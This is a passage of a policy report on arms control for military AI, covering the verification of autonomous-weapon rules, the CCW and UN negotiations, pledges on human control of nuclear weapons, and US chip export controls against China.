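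Another ICRC proposal may be easier to check. It would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. The rule is meant to protect civilians, since a bus that carried troops in the morning may be carrying civilians when the weapon arrives, while a tank remains a military target. It would also help investigators, because the wreckage usually stays where the target was hit. If autonomous drones kept destroying buses, the attacker would struggle to argue that the buses fit the definition.

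### Pledges that nobody can inspect

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans would decide on the use of nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. To check this, an inspector would have to follow the whole path from satellite warnings to the order that launches a missile. No nuclear power would agree to such an inspection, because a rival that knew this path would know where to cut it. The understanding Trump and Xi reached in November 2026 on major military operations has no public means of checking either, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

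A leader still has reasons to keep the nuclear pledge. A machine that could launch missiles would take away a power that presidents and party leaders guard closely. It might also fire on a false alarm like the one Stanislav Petrov dismissed in 1983, and the country that owned it would suffer the retaliation. These reasons hold whether or not the rival is honest, so neither side has to inspect the other's bunkers.

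Other rules have survived without inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann mention the bans on expanding bullets, on fragments that X-rays can't detect and on blinding lasers, which states regularly respect. Breaking them would gain an army very little. Restraint with poison gas relied more on fear of retaliation. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the 1925 Geneva Protocol would cease to bind them if an enemy broke it. That threat worked because soldiers notice a gas attack. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme shows that a government may cheat when it expects a military gain and nobody can see the violation.

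The nuclear pledge can't rely on the threat that kept gas off the battlefield, because a rival might never notice a violation. It will last only as long as leaders think automation would make them less safe. Suppose an automatic launch system added a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a mistaken launch, but cut the chance of a surprise attack by a tenth because it guaranteed retaliation. If leaders thought the two disasters equally bad and put the yearly chance of an attack at 1 in 10,000, the system would add ten times as much risk as it removed. If they put that chance at 1 in 100, it would remove ten times as much risk as it added. The risk of a mistaken launch would also grow in a crisis, but frightened leaders might not allow for that.

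This calculation depends mainly on whether the rival could kill the leaders or cut their communications before they could respond, and hardly at all on whether the rival has automated its own launches. AI that helped an attacker find command posts and missile launchers could therefore undo the pledge even if both sides had kept it. Submarines that are hard to find and radio links that survive an attack do more to protect the pledge, because they give a president time to decide.

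A government that automated its launches to deter a rival would have to tell the rival, because a secret system would deter nobody. The Soviet Union nevertheless kept its "dead hand" launch system secret, perhaps because it was meant partly to assure Soviet leaders that someone would retaliate. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to take the final step to launch, which suggests that even a frightened government was reluctant to leave that step to a machine.

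A drone commander doesn't have the same reason for restraint. A force that waits for human approval acts more slowly than one that doesn't, and against an equal opponent it can lose its weapons before they fire. Altmann expects an arms race to begin as soon as one important state deploys autonomous weapons, because others will fear falling behind. The delay matters less against a much weaker enemy, and an unverified rule might hold. In a war between major powers, the rule would probably last only until one side suspected the other of cheating, and a few unexplained drone strikes could be enough to raise that suspicion.

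### Comparing the checks

The table compares methods for checking chips and training runs with methods for checking military uses. It assumes that states have agreed to the inspections and set them up, which they have not done.

| | Compute limits | Rules on autonomous weapons | Nuclear-command pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders could observe | Chips, buildings, power use and records of training runs | Records of human approval, wreckage and the speed of reactions | Public statements and doctrine |
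| How soon cheating would show | Within about a month of the end of a large run on listed chips; possibly never at a hidden site | After the first attacks, with a full audit up to a year or so later | Perhaps only after a launch |
| What the inspected state would reveal | The location of data centres, and possibly commercial or military secrets | Its bases, the timing of its attacks and some combat video | Nothing at present; under inspection, the weak points of its launch system |
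| How fast breakout could be | About a month for 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 permitted chips | Minutes or hours, if the software is ready | Unknown, because outsiders would not see the work begin |

Compute limits are the easiest of the three to check, at least for the largest training runs. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), research done mainly under contract for OpenAI, gives some support for this. It finds that the strongest widely used inspection system for each of three types of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure, although weaker earlier systems had significant ones. On that basis, it expresses "qualified optimism" about verifying limits on AI development that needs a great deal of compute, provided governments prepare.

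A rival might discover a forbidden training run only after the model was finished, which would be too late if the model gave its owner a decisive advantage. Late discovery matters less with most autonomous weapons, because a few illegal strikes rarely decide a war and the victim could change its own software in response. It matters more with an autonomous weapon that could threaten a rival's nuclear forces. Gubrud and Altmann claim only that their scheme is good enough for weapons aimed at people and at targets of no strategic importance. They think states would need stronger measures for anything more dangerous, and they leave these to be worked out later.

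## What have states agreed about military uses of AI?

Governments have agreed on draft rules for autonomous weapons, several voluntary declarations, and two understandings between American and Chinese presidents. They have not agreed on a treaty about military AI, or on any of the checks that Gubrud and Altmann propose. The draft rules have come closest to becoming law.

### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

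The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Its parties add protocols on particular weapons, including a ban on blinding lasers and rules on mines and incendiary weapons. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, according to Fox News' *UN revisits 'killer robot' regulations as concerns about AI-controlled weapons grow*. In 2016 they set up a group of governmental experts, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

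In 2019 the experts agreed on 11 guiding principles, one of which was that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Review conferences take place about every five years and can give the work a new direction. At the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, many governments wanted to go further, but the United States, Russia and India were among the countries that refused to negotiate a treaty.

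In 2023 the parties set the disagreement aside by leaving the legal question open. They told the experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). An instrument can be a treaty or a declaration with no legal force, so delegations could negotiate the wording of rules without deciding whether those rules would be legally binding.

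The Netherlands chaired the group and circulated successive drafts. On 4 September 2026 the experts adopted their final report by consensus, UN transcripts show. The Dutch foreign minister announced the next day that 128 countries had agreed on the text, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. A drone that can only follow a target marked by its operator does not meet this description. The description does seem to cover the Phalanx gun in automatic mode, although few governments want to give up such ship defences.

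Under the draft, states would ban autonomous weapons that no commander could use lawfully and limit how commanders use the rest. The ban would add little, because the laws of war already forbid weapons that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. The limits would add more, because although commanders already have to take precautions to protect civilians, no treaty specifically requires them to restrict how long or how widely an autonomous weapon may search.

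By September, 76 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of this text, and 130 had at some point supported a legally binding instrument, by Automated Decision Research's count. Support was weaker among the 26 states that spoke most often at the experts' March session. Of these, 13 supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position.

### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly has meanwhile passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year. Its members vote first in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and then in the full Assembly. The results below come from Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023), Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*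 and Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | What supporters asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Urgent attention to the problem |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | A new UN forum to discuss it |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Completed elements, "with a view to future negotiations" |
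| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations |

The request became firmer each year, yet support hardly changed. On 29 October 2026, only the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against the resolution. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained. The United States voted for the first two resolutions under Joe Biden but began opposing the resolutions after Trump returned to office. India opposed the 2023 resolution but neither opposed the one in December 2025 nor abstained on it.

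The General Assembly resolution was a recommendation. It put pressure on the Geneva conference held three weeks later, but it couldn't oblige anyone there to negotiate.

### The mandate of 21 November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference ended in the early hours of 21 November after five days. Seven countries led by Brazil had proposed negotiating binding rules. In October the United States had proposed a five-year process ending in a non-binding instrument, Excélsior reports, while the ICRC and campaign groups wanted the work done in one year.

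Conference president Julien Thöni, of Switzerland, said some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The parties settled on "elaborate" instead. Under the new mandate, the expert group will elaborate an instrument by consensus over 2027 and 2028. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which the parties have left open. It could be a binding protocol.

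The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding treaty was "still open", Anews reports. Critics included Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher who founded the Future of Life Institute. He complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

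The new mandate goes further than the old one, which the experts could fulfill by producing a list of elements. They now have to turn those elements into a document that governments could adopt. But the countries that opposed a treaty in November will still be taking part in 2028, and any of them can refuse to adopt the document.

### What the main governments want

American officials have long argued that existing law covers autonomous weapons and that more precise weapons could spare civilians. The Trump administration also objects to international control of AI more generally. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that when the administration voted against a broader resolution on military AI in 2025, it warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology. The United States had supported a similar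 resolution the year before. The 2025 resolution mainly urged cooperation and set up three days of discussion, so the administration was evidently objecting to what the resolution might lead to.

Russia also considers existing law sufficient. It spoke more often than any other country at the experts' March session, and advocacy groups blamed it for most of the obstruction at the review conference. Before the conference, it fought over procedure to keep the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine there. According to Anews, Nakamitsu regretted that procedural disputes had prevented any review of how countries were carrying out the convention.

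China says it favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured". Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior that this ambiguity is calculated. China also defines unacceptable autonomous weapons narrowly. In papers to the expert group, it has said that a weapon is unacceptable only if it is lethal, acts without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately and learns beyond what its designers expected. Almost no army would want a weapon with all five features. A drone that an operator can recall would not be banned, even if it chose every target itself.

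Israel voted against the last two resolutions. It holds that planners exercise judgement when they choose a specific target, and on that view much of today's practice could continue under a rule on human control. India considers a treaty premature and wants the talks to stay within the convention, where it has a veto. Pakistan has called for a ban since the talks began.

The treaty's supporters include Brazil, Austria, Mexico and the African members of the convention. On 22 October, France joined about 50 countries in calling human control over the use of force "urgent", but that is not the same as backing a treaty. The UN human rights office warns that weapons that hunt people could reach armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them, Anews reports. That argument should appeal to the major powers too. Armed groups and criminals won't sign a treaty, but a ban on production and sale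 would make the weapons harder for them to buy.

The ICRC considers the November result a missed opportunity. Besides its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, it wants a treaty to prohibit those whose effects nobody can adequately predict and to restrict all others.

### How one country can stop a treaty

Any one of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision by objecting, Khaama Press notes. A government rarely has to do so openly, because the others usually take out a word once it makes clear that it will object. In November, they took out "negotiate" after such a threat.

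The United States and Russia have reasons to veto a protocol on autonomous weapons even though the convention's protocols bind only the countries that join them. Allies that had joined might refuse to take part in operations using the banned weapons, and manufacturers might find it harder to sell them. Over time, a widely accepted rule can also become customary law, which binds states that never joined the protocol.

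Supporters could avoid the veto by negotiating outside the convention. In 1996 the convention's parties agreed to only modest limits on land mines, so Canada invited willing governments to write a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, and 122 countries signed it 14 months later. Norway did the same for cluster munitions in 2007 and 2008. Supporters could also use the General Assembly, where most decisions need only a majority vote, as states did to negotiate the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

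A treaty made this way could be finished within two years and could include the ban on attacking people that the United States and Russia would never accept in Geneva. It might also affect countries that don't join. The United States never joined the mine ban, and it gave Ukraine some anti-personnel mines in 2024, but it has hardly used them itself since 1991.

The drawback of an outside treaty is that the most heavily armed countries would probably not join. None of the 74 states that had joined the nuclear ban by October 2025 had nuclear weapons. A treaty among Brazil, Austria and New Zealand would not stop American and Chinese drones from firing on each other. It could still protect civilians in other wars by making the weapons harder to sell, so an outside treaty makes more sense as a humanitarian measure than as a way to stabilise relations between major powers.

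The threat of an outside treaty may also help the talks in Geneva, because a major power might prefer a mild protocol that it helped write. But supporters of a strong ban can also veto one. In 2011 the United States backed a protocol that would have allowed some cluster munitions, and about 50 countries rejected it because it would have weakened the complete ban many of them had already joined.

### Voluntary declarations

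In February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, the United States published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it promise to review new systems for legality, test them throughout their service, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They also promise that senior officials will oversee the most consequential uses. By late 2024, 58 countries had endorsed it, but not China, Russia or India. The first version included a sentence committing nuclear-armed states to keep human control over nuclear decisions, but the United States dropped it from the final version of November 2023.

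The Hague meeting was the first of three summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, which the Netherlands and South Korea started.

| Summit | Result | Countries that endorsed it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | A general call to action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | A "blueprint for action" | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 20 principles, including risk assessments and clear chains of command | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

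Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed at A Coruña. The number of signatures fell partly because the texts became more specific. The American government had also changed between the second and third summits, and relations between the United States and its European allies were poor in early 2026.

The United States also has a national rule, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires most autonomous weapons to pass a review by senior officials before formal development and another before units receive them. It does not ban these weapons, though it is often described as a ban. Weapons that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden attack under an operator's supervision are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need.

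OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon in early 2026 cited the 2023 version of the directive. A defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress but must notify Congress of changes. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgement and accountability as the military adopts AI, but neither has passed. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

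### Nuclear command

Biden and Xi made their November 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons at a meeting in Lima, and both governments included it in their published accounts. The pledge is one sentence long and covers only the final decision to use the weapons, so each side is still free to use AI to analyse satellite warnings or advise the leader who decides.

A year later, on 1 December 2025, the General Assembly tried to set a broader rule. It demanded that states keep "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems until they have eliminated nuclear weapons, as quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The demand covers the sensors, computers and radio links as well as the decision to launch. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The opponents were the United States, Russia, Britain, France,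 Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations.

Six of the nine nuclear-armed states therefore voted against a text demanding human control of nuclear systems. Three of them, the United States, Britain and France, had made a similar promise in 2022, when they said they would keep humans involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. They could hardly have objected to the principle. They probably disliked that the demand was written mostly by countries without nuclear weapons, and that the text also looked forward to abolishing nuclear weapons.

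### The Shenzhen understanding

The most recent agreement is also the vaguest. Almost everything the public knows about it comes from Bessent's television interview on 20 November, the day after Trump met Xi. Bessent described it in three ways, using the administration's term "SI", or super intelligence, for AI:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
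- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

Taken literally, the first rule would require a person to take part every time a drone chose a target. Under the third rule, a president could order an invasion and leave every attack in it to software. Centrum.cz asks whether it would be enough for someone to approve the whole operation or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. The administration hasn't said which.

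The Chinese account is shorter and more general. Rediff (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure "that AI remains under human control". The foreign ministry's version didn't mention limits on military systems. None of the written statements after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has published a text. Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and the White House did not respond when Frudd's newspaper asked for more details.

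Bessent may have reported the conversation accurately, but without a written text like the Lima statement, Chinese officials aren't committed to his wording, and a later American administration could easily claim that the conversation meant less.

### Why promises are easier than limits

A president can make a promise like the one in Shenzhen much faster than a treaty, which takes years to draft and, in the United States, needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. A vague promise also lets each side keep its own interpretation. American officers can regard a commander's approval of a list of targets as human involvement, while Chinese officers may mean something else. And without inspections, neither side reveals its weak points. Coe and Vaynman think that having to reveal them prevents most arms control.

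States agree more easily to limits on things they don't want to do. In the Lima statement, Biden and Xi gave up an option that neither wanted, while binding rules on autonomous weapons would restrict drones that armies already use or plan to buy. But even voluntary texts don't always win support. The United States opposed the UN's resolutions on military AI and stayed out of the A Coruña declaration, though none of these texts was binding. It seems to accept general language more readily when its own officials choose the words.

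No armed force appears to have withdrawn, delayed or redesigned a weapon because of these international statements. Hegseth announced his new command seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Ukraine signed the A Coruña declaration and continues to develop drones that finish their attacks without a radio link, which the declaration doesn't forbid. Directive 3000.09 has probably had more effect than any of the international texts because Pentagon officials have to follow it, but it governs only American forces and lets them field autonomous weapons after the required reviews.

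The statements might matter more if the two governments used them to settle details. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. Without clear rules on which decisions people must make, he expects commanders under pressure to rely on the machine's recommendation. He also said there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war. American and Chinese officials could work through such scenarios without inspections, perhaps in the AI dialogue they agreed to hold in September. They would then have to say whether a person must approve each attack or only the operation as a whole.

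## Are US chip export controls a form of arms control, and what have they achieved?

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for sending the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China, and it has refused to license the best chips. Like many arms agreements, these controls restrict a rival's military potential, but the United States imposed them without China's consent and accepted no limit on itself in return.

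### Restraint without consent

American officials justified the controls by citing military risk. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that its rules of October 2023 would restrict China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) describes the rules of December 2024 as aimed at chips that could go into advanced weapons as well as AI. The controls also use lists of controlled goods, licences, and checks on the final user, which are tools taken from non-proliferation. Scharre and Lamberth count the Missile Technology Control Regime as arms control, although the countries it was meant to keep from getting missiles never agreed to it. By that standard, the chip controls are arguably arms control too.

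US chip export controls are not arms control by Schelling and Halperin's definition, which covers restraint that serves both sides. Countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. The US has offered China nothing comparable and has set no conditions that China could meet to have the controls lifted.

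The controls' aims also go well beyond weapons. Morrison Foerster describes a long effort to limit the compute Chinese companies need for frontier models, for civilian as well as military purposes. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024), the December 2024 rules were meant to delay China's advanced AI and hamper its chip industry. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, had said in September 2022 that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Unlike arms control, which usually aims to make the balance between rivals safer, this policy aims to tilt it toward the United States, which gives China an obvious reason to race.

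The controls are therefore better described as denial. They could become part of arms control if Washington offered to relax them in return for limits binding both countries. The trade truce of late 2025 was somewhat similar, in that each government held back because the other did, but it covered economic measures rather than weapons. BIS suspended its Affiliates Rule for a year from November 2025 (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). The rule had extended American blacklists to companies at least half owned by a listed one. China suspended some of its own export controls at the same time.

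### The Cold War embargo

The nearest precedent is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The United States and its allies used it to keep military goods and advanced civilian technology from the Soviet bloc between 1950 and 1994. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Officials from the member countries, 17 by the end, met in Paris and kept common lists of restricted goods. Any member could veto an exception.

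The embargo probably held back Soviet computing, but much of the damage came from Soviet planners' own decisions. In the late 1960s they chose to copy IBM's System/360 computers instead of developing their own designs, so their machines stayed years behind the ones they copied. CoCom's limits also did not always hold. Until 1957 its members applied stricter limits to China than to the Soviet Union, but the extra limits collapsed when Britain dropped them. In the early 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine secretly sold the Soviet Union equipment for milling submarine propellers. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, although the submarines had begun to get quieter before the equipment arrived.

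Washington and Moscow signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972 and the INF Treaty in 1987 while the CoCom embargo was in force. This suggests that chip controls need not prevent an AI treaty, but the Cold War treaties limited missiles that both sides already had. A treaty on AI would probably limit the same chips that the United States withholds from China, so Chinese negotiators could hardly discuss the treaty without discussing the export controls.

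China is also a much more important trading partner than the Soviet Union was. Before the controls tightened in 2023, China and a few smaller affected markets accounted for 20% to 25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Washington wrote most of the chip rules alone, whereas CoCom's members set theirs together. It applies them abroad through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods that foreign factories make with American technology. The Netherlands and Japan have since restricted exports of chipmaking machines too.

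### From the first rule to the H200

| Date | American measure | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the fastest AI chips and for machines that make advanced chips | Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, with slower connections |
| October 2023 | A new speed limit, and licences for more countries | Nvidia designed the weaker H20, and Chinese companies rented chips abroad |
| December 2024 | Limits on fast memory, and 140 more names on a trade blacklist | China banned sales of several minerals to the United States |
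| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule, with licences worldwide | The Trump administration never enforced it |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20, in effect a ban | Trump reversed the ban in July |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Beijing held up imports, and Nvidia stopped shipping in November |
| November 2026 | Licences for remote access | China threatened countermeasures |

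The October 2022 rule set two limits, one on a chip's speed and one on how quickly it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia kept selling to China by slowing the connections between its chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, says it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip that was legal to export to China when Nvidia introduced it.

In 2023 BIS dropped its connection-speed test and relied on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,840. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) adds that BIS also began to measure performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area, and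 extended licensing to 43 countries to stop resale. The H20 had a TPP of only about 2,370, but it kept fast memory, which suits running trained models.

Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, the most far-reaching of the controls, would have required a licence for advanced chips sent anywhere in the world, with broad exemptions for 18 allies and caps on what most other countries could receive (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). It also covered the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that it would have stifled American innovation (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

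Trump's policy then changed direction several times. His administration blocked the H20 in April 2025, allowed it in July, and in August got Nvidia to pay the government 15% of its revenue from selling the chip in China. On 8 December he announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 there for a 25% fee. The H200 is as fast as an H100 but has more memory. According to JD Supra (2026), the rule that followed in January 2026 ended the presumption of denial for chips with a TPP below 21,000. The H200 has more than six times the TPP of the H20, which the administration had blocked nine months earlier.

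Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler's defence that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". He has a point, since a fixed limit means less as chips improve, and the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's best by late 2026. BIS also capped shipments to China and Macau at half the number sold to American customers and required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips. The fee, which gives the US Treasury a quarter of the price, is harder to reconcile with the military rationale because it does not reduce any danger the chips pose in Chinese hands.

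### How the remote-access rule works

While BIS was restricting which chips Chinese companies could buy, those companies began renting access to chips abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. Many companies thought this was legal because the chips never entered China.

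The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre provides companies from restricted countries with more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The restricted countries are Macau and those under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.

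Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% utilisation, 750 chips do about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, or roughly 2 × 10²⁴ in 90 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take them almost 11 years. DeepSeek reported that V3's main training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which 750 chips could supply in five months. The threshold therefore rules out renting enough chips in one place for a frontier run, but allows enough to train a model like V3, DeepSeek's best of late 2024.

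A German data centre that rents 700 H200s to a Chinese company is under the limit. If it rents out another 100, it goes over and needs American permission, even though the chips are already in Germany. It can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between two buildings, because the limit applies across "linked data centers", or by renting to a non-Chinese company that trains models for a Chinese one. According to National Law Review (2026), suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the centre won't provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping.

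Shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence whoever the customers are, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely to pass them on. American companies operating in those countries are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. A separate exemption covers systems that recommend products or posts, if they generate no text, images or software.

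The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and its control on model weights. The US government has stopped rationing chips to most of the world and now focuses on who uses them. This puts a heavy burden on private companies, which have to find out who owns their customers' customers. A Chinese company could also rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected data centres. It couldn't easily train one large model across them, but it could run many copies of a finished one.

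How strict the rule is depends on decisions BIS has yet to make. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that officials will judge remote-access applications case by case, but will presume against direct sales of the best chips. The legal basis is also open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export, and had urged Congress to pass a law on remote access. BIS now says its 2023 rules already prohibited some renting of computing capacity. It also said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

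### What Chinese companies still obtained

Legal purchases fell, partly because of American rules and partly because China discouraged them. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to 27 April 2025, before the ban stopped the trade. After Trump reversed the ban, Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the chip. In July 2026, six months after the rule allowing H200 sales, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports. China had restricted imports to push its companies towards domestic processors.

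Sales then picked up. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related products in the quarter to 25 October. Financial Express reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and that around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. At $30,000 each, those 600,000 chips would be worth $18 billion, far more than the quarter's sales, so either Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as revenue or the count is too high. If the count is right, the chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about five days.

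On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping these chips to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Washington never approved Nvidia's request to sell its newer Blackwell chips there. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied hardest for sales to China, had just resigned as chief executive. He returned on 23 November, so the halt may not last.

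Smuggling filled part of the gap. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, of diverting some of the Nvidia chips it acquired in deals reportedly worth $12 billion.

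Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group all developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. The Indian Express article *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical "fingerprints" of Blackwell hardware in the published weights of leading Chinese models. These fingerprints are better evidence than rumour, but they can't show where the chips were. A developer that rented Blackwells in Malaysia could leave the same fingerprints as one that used smuggled chips in Beijing.

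Renting was probably the larger route. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. These shares are largely a result of the controls, since Chinese companies would have had less reason to rent chips in Southeast Asia if they could have bought them. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the new rule "sets everyone back in China". Tencent rents computing power, so he has reason to complain, but Chinese executives seldom admit that American controls hurt.

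### Chips made in China

The controls both help and hurt China's chip industry. Barring Nvidia's chips gives Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, customers it would otherwise have had to win away from Nvidia's better products. But without the best chipmaking machines, which the controls also bar, Huawei is limited in how many chips it can deliver.

So far, the limit on supply seems to matter more. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Without ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, Chinese factories have to print the finest circuits in several passes on older equipment, which costs more and spoils more chips. According to CSIS, Huawei had also used intermediaries to deceive TSMC into supplying more than two million processor dies for its Ascend 910B, before TSMC cut them off. Output figures from those years are therefore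 a weaker measure of what Chinese factories can make than they seem.

China wanted its own chips long before 2022. It set up a national chip fund in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority of its industrial plan in 2015, and Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 in 2019. But the third round of the national fund, in May 2024, was worth 344 billion yuan, about as much as the first two rounds together. The controls probably enlarged an effort that would have continued anyway, and they gave Chinese AI companies a reason to join it. DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027. Singh adds that other large Chinese companies still depend on CUDA, the software programmers use to run AI on Nvidia's chips.

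### The gap between models

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The gap had not closed by September 2026, when the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its index. The Chinese company Xiaomi, citing the same index, put its own best model at 46 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 44. The scores don't convert into months, and Chinese developers may have better unpublished models.

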